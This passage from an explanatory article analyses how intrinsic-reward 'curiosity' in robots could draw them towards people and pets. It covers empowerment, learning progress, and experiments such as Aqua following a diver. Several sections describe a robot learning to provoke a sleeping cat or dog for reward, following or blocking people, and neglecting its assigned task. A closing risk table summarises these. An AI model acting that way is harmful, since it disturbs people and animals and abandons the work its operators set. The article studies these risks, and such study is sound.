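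That is very little, and almost any new object would outweigh it. But in a home where everything else stays the same, it is the only progress the robot can make, and the scaling step that many engineers use would enlarge it. The changes also add up while the robot isn't observing them, so when a student comes home after three months at university, the robot has three months of changes to learn at once. A baby, who learns to roll over, crawl and walk within about a year, would keep the reward higher than an adult would.

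A sudden change would affect the three rewards differently. Suppose a woman takes up the violin. With γ-Progress, the old and new models are at first equally bad at predicting her bowing, so the reward starts near zero and grows as the new model improves. The critic still predicts the small errors from before she took up the violin, so the robot gets a large reward immediately. The error model in Learning Progress Monitoring also predicts small errors, but there the actual error lowers the reward, which may be negative until the error model has adjusted. A robot with that reward might avoid her first practice sessions and watch later ones. These predictions follow from the formulas but are untested, and they assume that the networks treat the violin as part of a familiar situation. By contrast, when Hou and colleagues' agent entered an unknown part of *Montezuma's Revenge*, its reward rose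 sharply.

A robot rewarded for learning progress could also lose interest in people without having learned much about them. In *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments*, Barkan and Gordon (2018) trained a simple network to predict the next image in ten seasons of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, at five images a second. The network learned only to predict that almost nothing would change, so its errors were largest where something moved, mostly at faces and hands. A second network, rewarded for those errors, learned to pick out these areas. Its attraction to people could last indefinitely under that reward. With a reward for learning progress, the attraction should have faded because the first network had stopped improving, even though it still predicted people poorly.

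Forgetting can make something familiar rewarding again. *Curiosity-Critic* points out that a reward based only on the latest observation does nothing to stop the world model from getting worse at things it learned earlier. If a robot's model of the cat deteriorates while it spends a week learning a guest's habits, the robot can earn the learning-progress reward again by relearning the cat's behaviour. A robot with a small memory might keep shifting its attention between members of the household for years.

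Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* that rewards for learning progress, like the other common kinds, sustain any one behaviour only for a time. Real zebrafish respond to the same situation in much the same way again and again. To make the interest last, the researchers replaced the slow-moving old model of γ-Progress with one that had learned in different surroundings and then stopped changing. The reward depends on how far the current model's predictions differ from the frozen model's, compared with the recent past. Simulated fish with this reward switched between swimming and resting much as real ones do when swimming fails to move them forward. If a household robot compared its current model with one frozen at the factory, the frozen model would never learn about the people in the home, and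 the difference between the two models' predictions could persist for as long as those people lived there.

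## Responsiveness: why things that react to the robot attract it

A television and a dog may be equally hard to predict, but only the dog reacts to the robot. *Contingency* is how much another thing's behaviour depends on what the robot does, and it is separate from unpredictability. Television static is unpredictable whatever the robot does, while a toy that squeaks whenever the robot beeps is fully contingent and fully predictable. A dog is in between, because it usually but not always barks when the robot beeps, and it also barks at other things, such as the postman.

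The rewards for prediction error, novelty and learning progress contain no term for contingency, which is how much events depend on the robot's actions. Things that react may still attract a robot with one of these rewards, because the robot can prompt them to do something instead of waiting. Another intrinsic reward, empowerment, measures contingency directly.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that a robot's actions could carry into its later sensations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, trace the idea to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005 and describe it as a measure of how well prepared an agent is. The formula is

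empowerment = max I(A; S′ | s), over all possible p(a)

Here s is the current situation, A the robot's action, S′ what it senses afterwards, and p(a) how often it chooses each action. I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about what follows:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H is the entropy in bits. To measure influence further ahead, A can stand for a sequence of actions.

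Suppose the robot can beep or stay silent, and records whether it hears another sound within a second. A vase never makes a sound. A television makes one half the time, whatever the robot does. A dog barks after 90 per cent of beeps and 10 per cent of silences, and the toy squeaks after every beep and at no other time. With the dog, the best mix of actions is to beep half the time. The robot then hears a bark half the time, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Knowing whether the robot beeped leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the empowerment is 0.53 bits.

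| Target | Squared prediction error after learning | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Vase (fixed) | 0 | 0 |
| Television (random) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dog (responsive, unreliable) | 0.09 | 0.53 bits |
| Toy (responsive, reliable) | 0 | 1 bit |

With these invented figures, a robot rewarded for prediction error would choose the television, and one rewarded for empowerment would choose the toy. The dog would be second choice for both robots.

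If the robot can do more than beep, living things can give it more empowerment than the toy can. With eight different sounds and a child who reacts differently to each, the empowerment can reach 3 bits. The toy can only squeak or stay silent, so it gives at most 1 bit.

Influence adds to a robot's empowerment only if the robot can sense it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is. Similarly, a robot without a microphone gains no empowerment from making a dog bark, though it might gain some if it can see the dog turn round in response.

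Empowerment also depends on the actions available to the robot, whether or not it takes them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures a person's empowerment in the presence of a robot, uses the best mix of actions to score the situation, not to predict behaviour. A robot that maximised its own empowerment might therefore stay close enough for the dog to hear it beep, even if it never beeped.

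People and pets can also lower a robot's empowerment. If a toddler keeps picking the robot up, it can no longer control where it goes by turning its wheels. The formula also treats the dog as a fixed part of the surroundings, although a real dog may get used to the beeps or start its own game. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

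According to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), calculating empowerment takes a notoriously large amount of computation, so engineers usually approximate it. Salge and colleagues also stress that it isn't designed to make an agent explore. A robot that already has a lot of influence has no reason to learn more, so empowerment complements curiosity rather than replacing it.

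### The robot on the play mat

The closest thing to a test with physical robots used learning progress instead. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, swing its front legs, bite and make sounds, but it couldn't walk. It could reach a cloth elephant's ear to bite and a hanging toy to hit. A second AIBO, the "adult", stood further away and ran a fixed program. If the first robot looked at the adult while making a sound, the adult repeated the sound in a lower voice.

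The learning program sorted the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and trained a separate predictor for each. The reward in a region was the fall in its predictor's average error over roughly the last 15 visits. At each step, the robot usually chose the action that led to the region where this error had recently fallen most, but 35 per cent of the time it acted at random. The robot treated the adult as just another object, because its camera detected only whether something with a tag was in front of it.

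In a typical run, which took about half a day, the robot went through four stages:

1. It moved at random and mostly had no effect on anything.
2. It concentrated on one kind of action at a time, but with the wrong targets. It tried to bite the adult, for instance, and barked at the elephant's ear.
3. It bit the ear and hit the hanging toy, often successfully.
4. It made sounds towards the adult and listened to the imitations.

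Oudeyer and Kaplan attribute the order to difficulty. Biting and hitting affected sensors with only two possible values, while the imitations varied continuously in pitch and length and so took longer to learn.

Most runs ended with the vocal stage, but Oudeyer and Kaplan were still collecting statistics when they published. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives figures for a version without the adult, from 200 runs of a simulation built from the physical robot's recorded actions. The full sequence, from looking around to well-aimed biting and hitting, appeared in 34 per cent of runs. The robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the ear in every run, and a period of repeatedly hitting the toy in 78 per cent. The stages therefore tend to come in this order, but there are many exceptions.

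The experiment shows that a robot with no reward for communication can come to spend its time exchanging sounds, but it doesn't show that responsiveness was the reason. Everything on the mat responded in some way, since the toy swung when the robot hit it. The adult was also the only source of sounds the robot could learn about, and Oudeyer and Kaplan acknowledge that they designed the robot and its surroundings to make communication special. An adult that made the same sounds at random times would have been a useful comparison.

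In the 2007 experiment, the sensor that registered the swinging toy also reacted when somebody walked past the mat. But Oudeyer and colleagues recorded only whether the robot was looking at one of the toys, so we can't tell whether passers-by attracted the robot.

It is also unclear how long the vocal stage would have lasted. Oudeyer and colleagues call the situations that offer the most learning progress "progress niches" and note that these disappear as the robot learns to predict them. A partner that only repeats sounds should soon stop being rewarding, while a parent who answers a child in new ways as the child learns would remain so for much longer.

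### Finding out whether anyone is responding

Javier Movellan's work started from an experiment with babies. In 1986, he and the psychologist John Watson seated ten-month-olds in front of a robot with a box for a head. For some, the robot made sounds in response to their own. For the others, it replayed what it had done in one of those sessions, so these babies saw and heard the same things but couldn't affect what the robot did. The babies with the responsive robot made five times as many sounds.

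Movellan (2005), in *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, asked how a robot should go about finding out whether anyone is responding to it. His robot can make a sound, and it registers whether it hears one. If somebody is responding, sounds should be more or less frequent between about 0.8 and 2.4 seconds after the robot's own than at other times. Movellan took these limits from four people, aged 4 to 35, whom he had asked to talk to an animated character. Butko and Movellan (2010), in *Detecting contingencies*, write the reward as

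r = −H(S | h)

where S is whether a responsive partner is present and h is everything the robot has done and heard. If the robot considers both answers equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If it is 99 per cent sure of either, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

The best policy is to make a sound, wait until the time for a response has passed, and listen to the background for a while before trying again. Nobody had programmed this turn-taking. In a simulation, the robot started with a 1 per cent probability that a partner was present, and considered one more likely than not after four responses, or about 30 seconds. It left an average of 5.92 seconds between its sounds, and one of the babies studied in 1986 had left 5.83. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the baby's figure comes from 43 seconds of video, and the researchers had found that baby's behaviour especially telling.

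The method also ran on a small humanoid robot. Butko and Movellan report that in ordinary offices it needed three or four sounds to detect reliably whether somebody was responding, and only a few more in the noise of a conference poster session. They observed this in demonstrations, and Movellan says quantitative evaluations were lacking.

The engineer chose the question this robot is rewarded for answering, so the robot does not discover for itself that responsive partners are interesting. It is also rewarded as much for the answer "no" as for "yes". Butko and Movellan make the same point about the baby, who they say would have been just as happy to find out that the robot wasn't responding. Once this robot is sure of the answer, it can learn almost nothing from more beeping, so it should beep at the person less.

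In a home, whether anyone was listening would keep changing as people came in, put on headphones or started a phone call. The 2005 model assumes that a partner is either there throughout or not at all. In *A barebones communicative robot based on social contingency and Infomax Control*, Tanaka and Movellan (2008) worked on a robot that could update its model of people. A robot whose model allowed for changes in people's attention might beep every so often to check whether anyone was listening again.

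Learning this policy by trial and error takes much longer than using it. In Butko and Movellan's simulations, the learner needed up to 60,000 sounds, which they equate to 200 a day for a baby's first ten months. It then performed 99.5 per cent as well as the best possible policy. A manufacturer would presumably do this training in simulation rather than in a family's home.

### Gordon's argument

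Goren Gordon, who had worked on the experiment with the sitcom, made a broader claim in *Social behaviour as an emergent property of embodied curiosity* (2019). When curious robots explore human-like environments, the article argues, their behaviour develops in layers, much as a baby's does. The last layer consists of social behaviours, namely detecting faces, tracking them and making facial expressions that attract attention. Gordon concludes that curiosity may be the origin of many social behaviours, provided the environment is social. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

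1. A curious robot learns easy things before hard ones.
2. In a human environment, people are what remains to be learned.
3. The robot therefore comes to look for faces and follow them.
4. It finds that its own expressions change what people do, and uses them to get attention.

The play mat experiment supports the claim that robots tend to turn to easy things first. Whether people are what is left to learn after that depends on the reward and on what else is in the room. In Kim and colleagues' room, nothing else was as complicated and learnable as the animate spheres.

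In the sitcom experiment, the network picked out faces, but it also picked out moving hands, and the actors couldn't react to it. So a curious robot may well look at faces, but it could do so while treating them only as patches of movement.

To learn expressions that grab attention, a robot needs a partner whose reactions actually depend on what it does, and the evidence for this step is the weakest. The robot on the play mat learned to make sounds towards a partner, but the partner was programmed to answer every time. Doyle and colleagues' virtual infant also had a scripted caregiver, and with some rewards the infant still ignored the caregiver or used it mainly to get balls. A real person might ignore a robot's first few grimaces, and a robot that gets no reaction while it is still exploring may never learn that its face can cause one.

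Even if every step of the argument holds, "curiosity alone" can only mean that the robot has no separate reward for being with people. Someone still has to give it a face that can make expressions and a camera that can pick out faces, and it still needs people who will spend time with it.

### Learning to provoke a reaction

A robot may learn to provoke reactions because they bring it reward, even without being programmed to. The cat in the earlier example gives a reward of 0.4 per second when it is awake and nothing when it is asleep. If a beep wakes it one time in ten and it then stays awake for ten minutes, each waking brings 600 × 0.4 = 240, so each beep brings 24 on average. If nothing else in the room is unpredictable, the robot will learn to beep at sleeping cats.

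How long this goes on depends on the reward. A robot rewarded for prediction error gets the most reward from unreliable responses. The noise floor is zero for a dog that always answers and peaks at 0.25 for one that answers half the time. Ignoring the robot now and then could therefore encourage it more than answering every beep.

A robot rewarded for learning progress would stop provoking the dog once it could learn nothing more from the dog's reactions. A novelty reward would encourage the robot to look for new ways to provoke the dog once the usual bark had become familiar. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that seeks prediction errors developing a similar habit with a wall, which it keeps running into because it can't predict how it will bounce off.

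Being drawn to people in this way is different from wanting company. A robot that wanted company would prefer a person to a machine that made the same sounds and movements, but these rewards are the same for both. They also don't distinguish a laugh from an angry shout, which is one reason provocation could become a safety problem.

Empowerment would produce the behaviour most easily mistaken for companionship. A robot with this reward might sit quietly beside a man reading a newspaper because he would look up if it beeped. But it would leave him for a control panel if it could produce more distinguishable effects there.

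### Whether the attraction is a defect

Developmental roboticists, who build robots that learn somewhat as children do, regard the attraction as useful. Oudeyer and Kaplan wanted to explain why children keep working at language long after they can get food and comfort with a few words. They propose that talking to people is a rich source of learning progress. They argue that it is easier to explain how a general drive to learn evolved than how a special drive to communicate did. They don't claim that the drive to learn is the only one children have, and they present the robot as a metaphor to think with, not a model of a child.

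Research on babies gives this view some support. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which a ribbon connects one of a baby's limbs to a mobile above the cot. With one arm connected, two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm more. Being sensitive to what responds to them seems to help babies find out which movements have an effect, and it could help a robot in the same way.

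People can also help a robot that gets their attention. *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* points out that robots built to be curious often make no use of the people around them. It describes an exception, a robot that measures its progress in finding its way and expresses "frustration" when stuck so that somebody comes to help.

The opposing view starts from the robot's assigned task. *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot* treats curiosity as a kind of off-task action and notes that earlier work on interactions with curious robots had not examined how people perceive them. In an example from Mavor-Parker and colleagues, a warehouse robot is distracted by another robot whose aims it doesn't understand, and the attraction has no benefit.

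Both sides have a point, but the favourable view holds for robots rewarded for learning progress, not for those rewarded for raw prediction error, which can keep provoking a dog for months without learning anything. The setting also matters, because the adult on the play mat was a machine that only had to respond, while a person at home may have other things to do.

### Responsiveness or mere movement

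Researchers could adapt the 1986 experiment with babies to test whether responsiveness attracts robots. One group of robots would meet a dog, or a mechanical stand-in, that responds to them. A second group would get a replay of the same barks and movements at the same times, so the only difference would be that these didn't depend on what the robots did. The researchers would then compare how long the robots in each group stayed nearby.

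The result should depend on the robot's reward. In the earlier table, the responsive dog leaves an error of 0.09. If the robot beeps half the time, the replay also contains a bark half the time, but the barks no longer depend on the beeps, so the error stays at 0.25, as with the television. A robot rewarded for prediction error should therefore prefer the replay. A dog's responsiveness helps this robot only if it lets the robot get more unpredictable behaviour from the dog. A robot rewarded for learning progress should prefer the responsive dog while it learns how the barks depend on the beeps, which lowers its error by 0.16, and then lose interest. A robot rewarded for empowerment should keep preferring the responsive dog.

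Results so far suggest that things don't need to be responsive to attract a robot. In *Curiously Adaptive Growing Intelligent Neural Gas*, an AIBO rewarded for learning progress watched three circles on a computer screen. It concentrated on the circles whose paths it could learn to predict and ignored the others, although none of them reacted to it. Peekaboo, the one responsive behaviour in Kim and colleagues' room, made no significant difference.

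A replay would not show whether it matters that the partner is alive. To test that, the researchers could let a robot choose between a person who ignores it and a machine that responds to it. If the robot chose the machine, responsiveness would have attracted it more than anything the person did.

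## What curious robots have done around people and animals

The clearest account of a curious robot following a person is in *Modeling Curiosity in a Mobile Robot for Long-Term Autonomous Exploration and Monitoring* (Girdhar and Dudek, 2015), which describes a test in the sea off Barbados. The robot, called Aqua, swims with six flippers and carries a wide-angle camera. Its program steers it towards sights that its model of the surroundings describes poorly. Girdhar and Dudek wanted to see how Aqua would behave with a fish, but they couldn't get one to cooperate, so they used a scuba diver instead. As soon as the diver came into view, Aqua was drawn to nothing else. It followed the diver and hovered overhead when the diver stopped moving.

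The diver was Girdhar himself, according to *A Smarter Undersea Robot*, an article from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, where he went on to work.

### How Aqua chose where to go

Aqua's program divides its view into cells and describes each cell by small visual features, such as corners and patches of texture. It sorts these features into up to 64 *topics*, which are groups of features that tend to occur together. Nobody labels the topics, but one may turn out to correspond to sand and another to coral. The program then scores each cell by its topic perplexity:

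perplexity = exp(−(1/W)·Σ log p(zᵢ))

Here W is the number of features in the cell, zᵢ is the topic of feature i, and p(zᵢ) is that topic's share of everything the robot has seen on its path. If half of what Aqua has seen is sand, a cell of pure sand scores 2. If the topic for a diver's wetsuit makes up 1 per cent, a cell full of wetsuit scores 100, and a cell that is half sand and half wetsuit scores about 14. The logarithm of the score is the average of −log p, which is the definition of novelty given earlier, so Aqua was seeking novelty, although Girdhar and Dudek also call such sights surprising.

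The probability that the robot moves to a neighbouring cell g is proportional to

weight(g) = perplexity(g) / Σⱼ nⱼ/d²(g, cⱼ)

where nⱼ is how often the robot has visited cell cⱼ, and d is the distance between the two cells. The sum acts as a repulsion from places the robot has already visited, and is strongest close to places it has visited often. Aqua follows this rule from the start, so it never has to learn by trial and error that approaching a diver pays.

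Girdhar and Dudek first tried the rule on three large images, two aerial views and one picture of a coral reef. After paths of 80 steps, the resulting model shared 1.05 to 1.51 times as much information with a human's labels as the next best method's model did. On paths of 320 steps or more, a rule that used only the repulsion did equally well. Scoring individual features instead of topics worked surprisingly badly. Girdhar and Dudek suspect that this version got stuck in places with complicated textures, much like the agent that Savinov and colleagues saw lingering near patterned walls.

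Coral could attract Aqua much as the diver did. In one of two other sea trials, the robot started near a coral head surrounded by sand, soon moved to the coral, and returned to it several times after straying over the sand. In the other, it kept to the plants and corals scattered over the sea floor.

The hovering also fits a novelty reward better than a reward for prediction error, because a motionless diver is easy to predict but still looks unlike sand and water. An air tank lying on the sand might therefore have attracted Aqua just as well. The diver should also have attracted Aqua less over time, because once the wetsuit topic made up a fifth of everything the robot had seen, a cell full of wetsuit would score only 5.

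We can't check this against the trial, because Girdhar and Dudek describe what a video shows and don't report how long Aqua followed the diver or how often they repeated the test. They also didn't compare the diver with an object. The trial shows that a robot with a novelty score can follow a person without being told to, but not how strongly or reliably it does so.

### Why avoiding familiar places doesn't prevent following

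The repulsion in Aqua's rule pushes the robot away from places it has already been. This doesn't protect a moving person from being followed, because the person keeps leading the robot to new places.

Suppose Aqua has swum a long way in a straight line through cells one metre wide, visiting each once. The repulsion for the cell straight ahead is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64. For a cell to one side, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10 and so on, or about 2.08. If both cells look equally interesting, the robot is about 26 per cent more likely to go straight on than to turn to that side. The repulsion therefore helps the robot follow a diver swimming ahead of it.

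When the diver stops, the robot's visits build up around the same spot, and the repulsion starts to push it away. But a cell full of wetsuit scores 100 and a cell of sand scores 2, so the repulsion would have to be fifty times as strong at the diver as over the sand before the robot became equally likely to choose either. Aqua's curiosity scores also had a decay factor of 0.7, which Girdhar and Dudek credit for the robot's returns to the coral head. It could return to a resting diver for the same reason.

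In a flat, this kind of repulsion would be weaker still. A robot that follows a toddler from room to room soon visits every room many times, so the repulsion becomes similar everywhere. Since only the ratios between the weights matter, the repulsion would hardly affect where the robot went. To discourage following, a penalty would have to depend on how long the robot had been with the toddler, wherever they were.

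### Robots inside a gallery wall

*Accomplice* describes an art installation of the same name, for which Saunders and Gemeinboeck built a temporary wall in front of a gallery wall and put robots in the gap. People were in front of the temporary wall. Each robot was a carriage that could move two metres up and down and seven to eight metres sideways. It had a camera, a microphone for hearing knocks on the wall, and a motorised punch.

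Unlike Aqua, these robots learned by reinforcement learning. Their reward combined surprise with novelty, measured as the difference between the current image and all earlier ones. A robot could earn this reward by punching a hole, because this changed its camera's view. Once the holes were big enough, the robots could also see the visitors, who became part of what they studied.

Accounts of what happened next differ. FACT, an arts centre in Liverpool, writes in *Accomplice*, its description of the work, that the robots "watch and follow onlookers through the space" to relieve their own "boredom". Saunders and Gemeinboeck write that visitors were keen for the robots to see them, but that the robots "soon lose interest" and go back to punching holes.

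The artists' account deserves more weight because it describes how visitors and robots behaved, whereas FACT's text reads like a summary of the idea. Scanlines' *Zwischenräume*, an entry in a media art archive, uses almost the same sentence as FACT to describe an earlier installation by the same artists. The artists' and FACT's accounts don't directly contradict each other, since a robot could follow a visitor along its rail for a few seconds before turning away. Nobody had measured this, but Saunders and Gemeinboeck were planning studies in Britain and China that would, for the first time, relate the robots' actions to the visitors' movements.

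The robots' reward may explain why they lost interest in visitors. A visitor seen through a hole is new at first, but the robot can't make the visitor do anything else. It can, however, make a new pattern of cracks with its punch at any time. This resembles the simulations in which noise that agents could produce on demand trapped them more effectively than noise they had to find. A household robot that could get new images by pulling books off a shelf might likewise lose interest in the family.

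### A sculpture that seemed to follow people

In *Interacting with Curious Agents*, Chan, Gorbet and colleagues (2016) wanted a sculpture's curiosity to involve its visitors. Their test sculpture had lights, vibrating motors and acrylic fins that curled when wires pulled on them. Each part had its own small learning program, which was based on the one Oudeyer and colleagues used for the robot dog on the play mat and was rewarded for learning progress. Infrared sensors detected people nearby, and motion sensors detected when somebody touched a fin.

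The researchers expected the sculpture to learn its own mechanisms first. People would then be the hardest thing left to predict, so the sculpture would concentrate on actions that made them react. This is similar to Gordon's argument about social behaviour, but applied to a machine that is fixed in place.

Ten people each spent about 20 minutes with the sculpture, one at a time. It ran the curious programs for half of that time and followed a designer's script for the other half. The participants didn't know there were two versions. Afterwards, one wrote that the sculpture sometimes "seemed to be following me" because parts behind them started to move.

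The remark is weak evidence of attraction. The participant had seen both versions, and the impression may have come from the scripted one, which was designed to react to people immediately and consistently. The parts of the curious version were also linked, and the researchers expected a disturbance in one part to spread gradually to its neighbours. So a fin could move behind someone who had just walked past, even if no part had learned to seek a reaction. People also see responses that aren't there. Another participant kept making noises at the scripted version until the end of the session, although it couldn't respond to sound.

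Curiosity also didn't make the sculpture more interesting to people. Participants who saw the scripted version second gave it an average interest rating of 6.0, while those who saw the curious version second gave it 4.375. Chan and colleagues treat this difference as significant, but its p-value of 0.068 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the other comparisons showed no clear difference. Some participants found the curious version random or unresponsive. People who can't tell that a robot is reacting to them may well stop reacting to it, which would leave it with less to learn from them.

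### The Hertfordshire experiments

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire also tested how people respond to a curious robot, this time one that could move around. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2022), in *Human perception of intrinsically motivated autonomy in human-robot interaction*, used a toy version of BB-8, the ball-shaped robot from *Star Wars*. Its intrinsic reward was *predictive information*, which measures how much the robot's past sensations reveal about its future ones:

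predictive information = H(future) − H(future | past)

where H is the entropy. The reward is high only if the robot's sensations are both varied and predictable. Suppose a sensor has four possible readings. If it always shows the same one, the predictive information is zero, because there is nothing to predict. If the readings come at random, it is also zero, because the past doesn't help. If all four come round in a fixed order, it is 2 bits. For the real robot, the researchers used an approximation that looks back only two time steps and constantly adjusts the robot's networks. It assumes that prediction errors are small and follow a bell curve, which they acknowledge is no longer strictly true when a person interferes.

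The robot rolled around on a circular table 91 centimetres across, with a low foam wall at the edge. Twenty-four participants could stand anywhere around the table and nudge or block the robot with a wand. Each spent about five minutes with the curious version and five with a version that reacted to its sensors but had stopped learning. Their task was to find out whether the two versions behaved differently.

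Participants rated the curious robot as warmer than the other robot, by a median of 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.007), and about equally competent. They also found it more animated, possibly because it could roll backwards and wobble while the other could only go forwards. In a later experiment that addressed this problem, participants could hardly tell the two robots apart but still rated the curious one as warmer, according to Scheunemann's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction*.

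None of this shows that people attracted the robot. Its programs received only its acceleration, its rate of turning and the speed of its two wheels, so it could detect a person only when the wand changed one of these, and it couldn't tell where anybody was standing. In a preliminary experiment, the robot sometimes rolled towards the open side of the table, where the participant sat. The participants thought it was trying to throw itself off the table, whose edge it couldn't sense, rather than approaching them.

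The thesis also reports that participants preferred to keep interacting with the robot they rated warmest. A curious robot may therefore spend more time near people because they stay with it, even if its reward does not draw it to them.

Other researchers have made an intrinsic reward depend on people directly. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) describes work with Pepper, a humanoid robot that could wait, look towards a person, wave or offer a handshake. According to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), a review, Pepper's reward depended on its error in predicting eye contact, smiles and handshakes. All three normally require a person, so the engineers had already chosen what the robot would be curious about. They had also programmed Pepper to turn its head to follow people whenever it detected them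 during an action other than waiting. For both reasons, we can learn little from its attention to people about what a general reward for prediction error would do. When offering a handshake, Pepper gripped anything that touched the sensor on its right hand, whether or not it was a hand, and said that it was nice to meet you.

### Following by design

Girdhar's later robot, the Curious Underwater Robot for Ecosystem Exploration, has followed animals for much longer than anyone reports for Aqua. Girdhar, McGuire and colleagues (2023) introduce it in *CUREE* as a robot biologists can use to study coral reefs. Near one reef in the US Virgin Islands, it followed a barracuda for five minutes and a stingray for several. By 2026 it had followed a barracuda for 9 minutes and 55 seconds over 296 metres, as Discover Wildlife's *Underwater robot stalks barracuda for 10 minutes* (2026) reports.

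But the researchers designed this behaviour, and the robot doesn't use an intrinsic reward to decide whether the barracuda is worth following. The robot receives a box drawn around the animal in one image. A tracking program then finds the animal in each new image, and the controller steers to keep it in the centre. WHOI's *Autonomous underwater robot discovers hidden coral reef "hotspots"* (2026) lists tracking important species as one of the robot's four behaviours, along with surveying fish, mapping sounds and homing in on sounds. Following the barracuda helped the researchers discover a part of the reef with a lot of marine life.

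The robot followed the barracuda more closely whenever the fish swam directly away. Its controller judges distance by how much of the image's width the animal takes up, and moves the robot closer when the animal looks narrower. A barracuda is long and thin, so it looks much narrower from behind than from the side. Girdhar and colleagues call this an "unforeseen emergent behavior", but it comes from the shape of the fish and would have happened without any curiosity. An observer could easily mistake it for curiosity about the retreating animal.

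Following is also easier to measure when it is designed into the robot, because the robot's task is known. *An Autonomous Sea Turtle Robot that Follows Marine Animals* (2026) lists nine pursuits in a large aquarium tank, lasting between 14 and 59 seconds. Some ended early to keep the animals safe. Four were of a green sea turtle called Myrtle, and two of those ended when she stopped swimming. Aqua, by contrast, stayed above the diver when he stopped.

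### Ignoring what the robot caused itself

A moving robot changes its own view all the time, and a crude surprise signal can mistake these changes for events. *DINO-Explorer*, a system for underwater robots, tries to remove them. Jin, Lessa and colleagues (2026), in *DINO-Explorer*, use a pretrained network to turn each video image into a list of numbers, and a second network to predict the next list. The surprise signal is

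S = ‖z − ẑ‖² + 0.5·(1 − sim(z, ẑ))

where z is the actual list, ẑ is the prediction, and sim measures how far the two point in the same direction.

To account for the robot's own movement, the system estimates how each part of the image has shifted and averages these shifts. If the robot turns, the whole background shifts together, but a passing fish moves only a small part of the image and barely affects the average. The predicting network receives this average along with the earlier images, so it can learn how a turn changes the view. In one example, the surprise caused by the robot's own manoeuvre largely disappeared, while the surprise caused by a fish that suddenly changed direction remained.

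Jin and colleagues tested the system on about three hours of video from surveys in the North Sea. Fifteen people judged which events were new. Accounting for the robot's movement reduced false alarms by 45.5 per cent and raised the score from 46.4 to 62.2 on a measure that combines false alarms with missed events, where 100 is perfect. However, measuring only how much each image differed from the previous one scored 59.5, so predicting the next image added little to this score.

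The judges agreed with 56.8 per cent of the system's alarms after watching the clips it picked out, but only 11.8 per cent of the alarms matched events they had marked beforehand without its help. They may have missed real events in hours of murky footage, or they may have been more willing to call an event new once the system had selected it.

A filter like this could make living things relatively more attractive to a household robot. A robot with a cruder signal might get plenty of reward from turning on the spot. If the filter removed that reward, a larger share of the rest would come from things that move by themselves, such as the cat. This is an inference, and the filter would also leave in changes unrelated to animals. The system's alarms, for example, included clouds of sediment, changes of light and the appearance of a reef.

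DINO-Explorer ran on recorded video, at 4.4 images per second on a powerful graphics processor, and does not steer a robot yet. It also averages over the whole image before it calculates surprise, so a robot using it could detect that something surprising had happened but not where. Jin and colleagues plan to add maps showing which parts of the image are surprising, and eventually to use the surprise signal to control exploration. A robot with both could turn towards the fish.

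### What nobody timed

To test whether people attract a curious robot, an experimenter could time how long it stays near a person and near an equally reachable object, then repeat the test with the same robot without its intrinsic reward. None of the physical experiments described here did this. Girdhar and Dudek reported no times, and the Hertfordshire researchers measured what people thought of the robot.

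Chan and colleagues came closest to having the necessary data. They recorded the activity of every part of the sculpture, and participants marked where they stood at eight moments during the session. The researchers used these records to study what interested people. The same kind of data could show whether the curious version was more active near people than the scripted one, although ten participants would be too few for a precise answer.

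Such an experiment would also have to separate the robot's movements from the person's. If a visitor walks up to the robot and stays for ten minutes, the time they spend together reflects the visitor's behavior more than the robot's. Asking the person to stay in one place would solve this, but it would remove much of the movement that is supposed to make people attractive to the robot. It would be better to count only the times when the robot approaches the person.

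### Whether today's home robots are curious

All these robots belonged to researchers or artists. The best-known general-purpose robots for the home mostly don't learn through curiosity. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, with deliveries planned for 2026, it said a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Figure, another maker of humanoids, reported in February 2025 that it had trained its Helix system on about 500 hours of recorded remote-controlled behaviour. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 system in unfamiliar homes, where robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms after learning mainly from human demonstrations.

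These robots learn largely by imitation, so training in effect rewards them for doing what a person did in a similar situation. They get no extra reward for seeing something they can't predict. Physical Intelligence later added reinforcement learning, but the reward was for completing the task.

Premise 1 of the argument, that the robot is rewarded for prediction error or novelty, appears to be false for these systems as their makers described them in 2025. If one of them follows a dog down the hall, it is more likely that someone is steering it, that the dog is on its route, or that it learned to follow from a demonstration. But the makers don't publish their full training code, so outsiders can't rule out an intrinsic reward at some stage of training or in a later version.

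## Physical risks and unwanted attention

There seem to be no published reports of an intrinsic reward leading a robot to injure a person or an animal. Most of the curious robots built so far were small, slow or fixed in place, and researchers usually stood nearby. Anyone who wants to trace a route from attraction to harm has to combine evidence from different machines:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
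| The robot follows someone | Observed once, when Aqua followed a diver |
| It stays closer and longer than its work requires | Inferred for homes, though Aqua did hover above the diver |
| It blocks someone's way | Inferred, though a simulated agent sought out doorways |
| It neglects its task | Measured, but only in simulation |
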